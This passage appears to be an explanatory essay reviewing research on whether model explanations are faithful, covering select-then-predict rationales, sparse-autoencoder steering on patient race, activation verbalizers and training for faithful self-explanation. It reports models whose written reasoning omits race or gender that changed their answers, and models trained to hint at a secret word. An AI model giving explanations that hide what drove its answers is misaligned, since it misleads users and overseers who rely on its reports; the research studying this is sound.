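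FRESH has three parts. A scoring model learns the task from full texts, and the researchers compute an importance score for each word from the model's attention weights or gradients. An extractor then keeps a fixed share of the text, either the individual words with the highest scores or the continuous span with the highest total. Finally, a separate classifier learns the task from these snippets alone and receives only a snippet for each prediction.

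The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the scoring model. Suppose that model relies on "sequel" but its attention weights favour "dull plot". Highlighting "dull plot" would then misrepresent what the scoring model relied on. But if the extractor passes only "dull plot" to the classifier, the classifier can't use "sequel", and the highlight accurately shows the user the classifier's input. Jain could therefore use attention weights as one way to choose the text, even though he had disputed their value as explanations a year earlier.

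The training method also avoids a weakness of the deletion scores, because the classifier is trained only on snippets, so a snippet isn't an unusual input for it.

The table compares average F1 scores for the best of four versions of FRESH, a model that reads the full text, and the better of two versions of Lei and colleagues' system.

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues |
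|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 20% | .90 | .81 | .74 |
| AGNews (topics of news articles) | 20% | .94 | .91 | .92 |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts only) | 10% | .73 | .68 | .53 |
| Movies (whole film reviews) | 30% | .95 | .94 | .87 |
| MultiRC (questions about a passage) | 20% | .68 | .67 | .64 |

FRESH nearly matches the full-text model on Movies and MultiRC but scores nine points lower on SST. SST sentences average 17 words, so the classifier sees about three words of each, whereas it sees 30% of each film review, or more than 200 words on average. FRESH also varied less across random starting points. Its best versions scored between .80 and .82 on SST, while one version of the older system scored between .49 and .83.

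Jain and colleagues then showed people snippets from 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC questions and asked them to choose the label, with three people judging each snippet. With unbroken snippets from FRESH, people were right 92% of the time on film reviews and 69% on MultiRC. With human-marked rationales, they were right 99% and 87% of the time.

Random snippets of the same length, also unbroken, gave 84% and 65%. A random third of a film review is usually enough to tell whether the critic liked the film, so some of FRESH's success on Movies comes from the length of its snippets. Its four-point advantage on MultiRC is four questions out of 100, too few to show that FRESH chose better passages. Jain and colleagues concluded only that their rationales were "reasonably plausible" and treated plausibility as a secondary aim.

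### What the snippet leaves out

FRESH guarantees that the classifier couldn't have read any text outside the snippet, but it doesn't show how the classifier used the text inside. If a 200-word snippet includes both "sequel" and "dull plot", the reader still can't tell which phrase the classifier relied on. An extractor that passed on the entire review would offer the same guarantee without explaining the prediction. Jain and colleagues acknowledged that FRESH doesn't readily show why it selected a particular snippet, and that they didn't clearly understand how the classifier used it. A hospital also can't use FRESH to explain a model it already runs, because FRESH replaces the model with a new one.

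In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2021) objected to all models that first select words from a text and then predict from them. The selector has access to the whole text, so it may in effect determine the answer and then select words that lead the classifier to it. In their invented example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned that "Iran" goes with negative reviews. It has also been trained on rationales marked by people, who avoid citing such a word, so it gives the classifier "disappointed" instead. The classifier answers "negative", and the highlight accurately shows what the classifier received, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have changed the answer.

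This is a serious problem for Wallace and his co-authors' purposes. The FRESH paper gives detecting sensitive features, such as gender, as a reason to want faithful explanations, but a selector could respond to a patient's gender or race and pass on only symptoms.

Jacovi and Goldberg also worried that the selector might encode the answer in its choice of words, for example by selecting the beginning of a text for one class and the end for another. They trained a separate network to predict a system's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. For FRESH, the network was right 35% of the time on AGNews, where guessing gives 25%, and 54% of the time on another set of film reviews, where guessing gives 50%. They said this doesn't prove the classifier uses such a code. The positions also reveal the length of the text, which may differ between classes. FRESH has less scope for such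 a code than systems whose parts learn together, because its extractor gets no feedback from the classifier. But the classifier can still learn from any accidental pattern in the extractor's choices.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people read a purpose into a highlight, which the two call social attribution. A reader may take the highlighted words for a summary the system made before deciding, or for evidence supporting a decision it had already made. Models like FRESH don't guarantee that either interpretation is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation should be faithful and also work the way its readers assume. *An Analysis of Neural Rationale Models and Influence Functions*, an MIT thesis, similarly argues that these models may be less interpretable than people expect.

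Jacovi and Goldberg proposed reversing the order. A model predicts from the full text, a selector picks a snippet, and the system checks that the same model gives the same answer on the snippet alone. This avoids any loss of accuracy, whereas they calculate that FRESH makes 90% more errors than a full-text model on SST and 20% more on Movies. It also prevents the selector from influencing the decision. But the check only tests whether the snippet is sufficient for the answer. "Disappointed" would pass if the model classifies that word as negative by itself, even if "Iran" had determined the prediction on the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that their highlights won't include all the evidence.

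Detecting the influence of "Iran" requires testing the whole system, including the selector. Deleting the word from the original review and rerunning the system would change the answer, even though the word was never in the highlight. ERASER was therefore wrong to exempt select-then-predict models from faithfulness scores if users take the highlight as the reason for the system's output, and the exemption is reasonable only if they take it as a record of what the final classifier read.

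### Jain, DeYoung and Wallace

Sarthak Jain was first author on the attention paper and FRESH, and shared equal credit for ERASER with Jay DeYoung and Nazneen Rajani. According to Jain's CV, Wallace supervised his doctorate from 2017 to 2022. His dissertation was *The Model Thinks What?! Interpreting Deep NLP Models with Rationales and Influence*.

"Influence" refers to influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if the training data had been different. Jain and Wallace wrote several papers on them, and Wallace was already discussing them in a September 2020 talk, according to Balajiee's notes. In one of these papers, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) looked for a small set of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction, and often found one for simple text classifiers. This applies the idea behind comprehensiveness to the training data instead of the input.

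Khoury College of Computer Sciences' *Jay DeYoung* describes DeYoung as a doctoral student under Wallace, and dblp's *Jay DeYoung* lists no dissertation among his publications to 2024. His later work moved towards summarizing medical studies. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2024), which he wrote with Wallace and others, examines whether a summary of several trials reflects the balance of their results. He also co-wrote a 2023 paper reporting that automatic scores for medical summaries disagree with human judgements. These papers concern faithfulness to source documents rather than to a model's reasons, but like ERASER, they examine whether a convincing text is accurate and whether the scores measure what people think they do.

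Wallace's student Sarthak Jain may have changed Wallace's mind about explanations, or they may have reached their view together. In 2016 Wallace was still presenting attention as an explanation, and the paper that challenged this practice had Jain as its first author. In *Sarthak Jain*, a Khoury College of Computer Sciences profile from his time as a student, Jain says that systems for medicine need guarantees and that "we need to open up these black boxes", which is close to what Wallace says. Jain's papers from before he joined Wallace were about sentiment analysis and question answering, which could suggest that he got the view from Wallace.

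## Whether language models' written explanations can be trusted

Researchers call a language model's written reasoning a chain of thought. Writing one often makes the answer more accurate, but the written steps may not be how the model reached that answer.

Work by Wallace's group gives one reason to doubt models' written explanations. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained three small models to answer commonsense questions, with examples that included a larger model's reasoning. The small models learned more when the reasoning came after the answer than when it came before. A model trained this way gives its answer first, so the answer can't depend on reasoning it hasn't written yet. The reasoning also didn't have to be coherent to help. On one set of questions, GPT-2 scored 63% after training without reasoning, 67% with reasoning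 before the answer, and 70% with the reasoning after the answer and its words in random order. A few key words helped as much as the full text.

These results are about why such training helps and don't test whether any particular explanation is faithful. Text before the answer clearly can affect it. When Wadhwa and colleagues shuffled reasoning placed there, GPT-2's score fell to 35%.

### Race and the stated reason

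Ahsan and Wallace tested faithfulness more directly. They wanted to know whether a model would mention a patient's race in its reasons if race had changed its answer. To be sure that race had changed the answer, they made the change themselves, inside the model.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations (the numbers that represent the input as the model processes it) into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ran hospital discharge summaries through two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models the most predictive feature responded to "African American", but it also responded to troubling associations such as incarceration and cocaine use.

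Ahsan and Wallace then steered each model by strengthening that feature:

$$z_r' = z_r + \alpha\, z_{\max} ,$$

where $z_r$ is the strength of the chosen feature, $z_{\max}$ is the strength of the most active feature, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. They converted the adjusted features back into activations and let the model continue. The push was small, with an $\alpha$ of 0.03 in the smaller model and 0.06 in the larger one.

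The models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. They were prompted to state the patient's race, answer yes or no, and then give their reasoning. Steering raised the rate of "yes" by 0.51 in the smaller model and 0.80 in the larger one. Steering with features linked to white patients changed it by −0.01 and 0.09. In one example, the smaller model wrote that the note didn't mention race, then answered "no". After steering, it gave the patient's race as African American, answered "yes", and cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

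Ahsan and Wallace searched all the reasoning for terms such as "African", "Black" and "racial", and found none. They conclude in their abstract that chain-of-thought explanations "should not be trusted in such settings".

That is a broad conclusion to draw from two small models. A keyword search can miss indirect references, and the models had just stated the patient's race, so they may have been less likely to repeat it, though a reader would still not learn that race had affected the answer. The models also gave their reasoning after the answer, so it was a justification rather than a chain of thought in the usual sense. A model that reasoned first might have written something different.

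Ahsan and Wallace chose $\alpha$ using 100 other summaries, partly based on how often the model answered "yes", so the figures show how far steering can push the answers rather than how these models normally treat Black patients. The intervention may also have added a suggestion of violence, because the feature also responds to incarceration and gunshot wounds, although Ahsan and Wallace describe the intervention as changing only race.

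Changing the question instead of the activations avoids these problems. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and traits, but never gender.

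Their general method uses a second language model to list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with each one removed in turn. They measure how much each removal changes the answers and how often the explanations cite that concept, then correlate the two. A score of 1 means that explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effect. On questions from medical licensing exams, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. With only 30 questions, the uncertainty is too large to rank the models; Claude's score could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.01 to 0.59. All three models are also old now.

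One question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. Removing the description of her mental state on arrival ("alert and oriented") changed Claude's answers more than removing anything else, yet its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which a physician would probably consider a good reason but which had less than a quarter as much effect on the answers.

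Leaving a detail out of an explanation is unfaithful only if the detail affected the model's answer. On the same exam questions, patients' demographic details had little effect on the two GPT models' answers, so the explanations, which rarely mentioned them, were faithful by this standard in leaving them out.

### Reading the features

If written reasons leave out race, a sparse autoencoder might still reveal it. Ahsan and Wallace investigated this too, with mixed results.

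It can be difficult to know what a feature represents. On Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, one Gemma feature had the label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it often responded to heart valve replacements. Another, labelled as being about highways, responded to "bypass" in its surgical sense. The labels had some basis, since the first feature does respond to text about replacing parts. But they came from general text and would mislead a clinician. Ahsan and Wallace had a larger model write new labels from clinical notes. Labels are explanations too, and these examples fit Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that researchers should judge faithfulness for a particular task and kind of input.

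They then tried to reduce bias by switching features off. When they asked the smaller model to invent patients with a history of cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and switching off the race feature lowered it to 46%.

That success did not carry over to more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from hospital notes or deciding whether to prescribe pain medication. The patient's stated race shifted the models' leaning towards "yes" or "no" in every task, sometimes in an unexpected direction. On pain medication, the smaller model leaned towards prescribing for Black patients and the larger one leaned against it. Switching off every race-related feature the researchers had identified changed the models' leaning by less than 3%. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap in four of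 the five tasks and overcorrected in the fifth.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that, in realistic notes, information about race may be spread across features that also carry clinical information, so removing it could damage the medical judgement. They also compare their method with a plain instruction. Orgad and colleagues want such comparisons to be standard, and cite a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did. On this evidence, sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding a suspicious association than for removing it.

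### Asking a second model

Unlike a feature label, which is short and fixed, a *verbalizer* is a language model that describes another model's activations in sentences, often in reply to a question. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, with Wallace as last author, asked whether these descriptions contain anything that people couldn't learn from the input to the model being described or by prompting that model.

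They examined two methods, Patchscopes and LIT. Patchscopes inserts the activations for one token into a verbalizer with no special training. LIT first trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations, then inserts the activations for the whole text. In the main experiments, the verbalizer and the target started as copies of the same model.

Earlier researchers had tested verbalizers on general knowledge. For example, the target model might read a text about the United States, and the verbalizer would have to name the country's currency from the activations. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave the same kind of model the text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3, this text-only model averaged 0.64, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral, the text-only model averaged 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. LIT scored higher than the text-only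 model in some categories, such as naming an athlete's sport, but a correct answer of "dollar" doesn't show that the verbalizer found anything in the activations beyond the words "United States".

They also showed that those words can be recovered from the activations. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations, then had an ordinary Llama 3 answer from the reconstruction. Its average was again 0.64, so a verbalizer could do well by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge.

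To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained the target model on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave the person's country, favourite food and four other details. In one version the details fitted the person's name, in another the researchers shuffled them, and in a third they made up the details as well as the people. The table gives averages over the six details for Llama 3.

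| Details of the invented people | Which model learned them | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | target | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | target | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Made up | target | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Made up | both | – | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Made up | verbalizer | – | 0.37 | 0.27 |

LIT could often guess a country from a name when the details matched the names. It lost most of this success when the details were shuffled, and the verbalizers got nothing right when the details were made up. They succeeded only after learning the same facts themselves.

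The most damaging result is in the last row, where the target had learned nothing about these people. A faithful description of its activations should have scored zero, but the verbalizers did about as well as when both models had learned the facts. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, because the verbalizer's training data had at most ten possible answers for each detail. Patchscopes also gets one attempt per layer of the verbalizer, and any correct attempt counts. But even the lucky guesses came from what the verbalizer had learned.

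The zeros in the third row are harder to interpret because a model can learn a fact without representing it clearly in the activations that a verbalizer receives. In the test where both models had learned the facts, a simple classifier trained on the target's activations averaged only about 0.25, about the same as LIT.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) raised a similar point after rebuilding the shuffled test from an earlier version of the paper. Their target models answered open questions about the invented people with over 80% accuracy but did little better than chance on reworded yes-or-no questions. Verbalizers trained on a wider range of tasks scored about 14% on open-weight models, compared with 5% without training. The score on Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%, but the wider training made no clear difference there.

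Karvonen and colleagues also studied models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Their verbalizer named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. The verbalizer had not learned the secret and the prompt didn't contain it, so this is good evidence that verbalizers can sometimes convey something about the target model. But the verbalizer was wrong about four times in five, and they warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low. An auditor would need another way to tell the correct answers from the wrong ones.

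Li and colleagues still call verbalization "potentially promising". They want controlled tests, for instance with questions that the target model and the verbalizer answer differently. If the target's activations changed the verbalizer's answer, that would suggest the verbalizer was describing the target. Their experiments mostly tested question answering, on models of about 8 billion parameters, so larger models might do better.

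### Helpful explanations that mislead

The most favourable evidence concerns models' explanations of their own answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help people predict what a model will do next. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income. Other language models saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without its explanation. The score is

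$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}} ,$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors and the score is 33%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped.

To check whether any sensible explanation would have helped, whoever wrote it, Mayne and colleagues substituted explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But the other models' explanations still achieved roughly nine-tenths of the score. Like Li and colleagues' text-only comparison, this indicates that much of what looks like information about a model's internals is available without access to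 them.

These results are compatible with Ahsan and Wallace's because explanations can improve predictions on average and still omit something important. Suppose explanations raise correct predictions from 70 to 80 out of 100, and race decided five of the 20 cases still predicted wrongly. The score is 33% even if no explanation mentions race. Steering also creates an unusual situation, whereas Mayne and colleagues used ordinary cases in which the models had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons.

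Mayne and colleagues also found that between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. On the income data, however, changes in race, sex or age were no more likely than usual to expose a misleading explanation, while changes in education and occupation did so more often. The researchers caution that an average score may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. A clinician reading a single explanation cannot tell whether it is misleading.

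### Training for faithfulness

Researchers have begun to train models to give more faithful explanations. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) hid each word of an input in turn to find the one that most affected the model's prediction, then trained the model to name that word. They counted an explanation as faithful if hiding the named word changed the predicted label. On one sentiment task, the share of faithful explanations from a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 12% to 30%. This is close to the rate for the words chosen by the hiding procedure itself, which changed the label only about a third of the time because often no single word decides a prediction. Training on one style of explanation also improved others, such as rewriting a sentence so that the prediction changes.

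Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) studied free-form explanations in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They added a word or phrase to a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. For example, inserting "secretly" into a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report could change the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". A faithful explanation should then mention the secrecy.

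Cheah and colleagues first trained models to identify whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this fairly well, but their explanations still tended to omit the insertions that mattered. A model can therefore detect an influence and still leave it out of its explanation. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when its explanation mentioned the insertion if, and only if, it had changed the answer. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and reached 0.69 on a dataset the models had not trained on.

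Any such training depends on the test that supplies the reward. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) treats current faithfulness scores as proxies, because nobody has a true record of a model's reasoning to check them against, and argues for using several. Cheah and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 models trained on random insertions improved a little at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion, but training on opinions didn't help with random insertions, and Qwen3 models showed no transfer in either direction. A model trained to disclose the influence of inserted words might therefore still not disclose that a patient's race influenced its answer, and a hospital would have to test for that separately.
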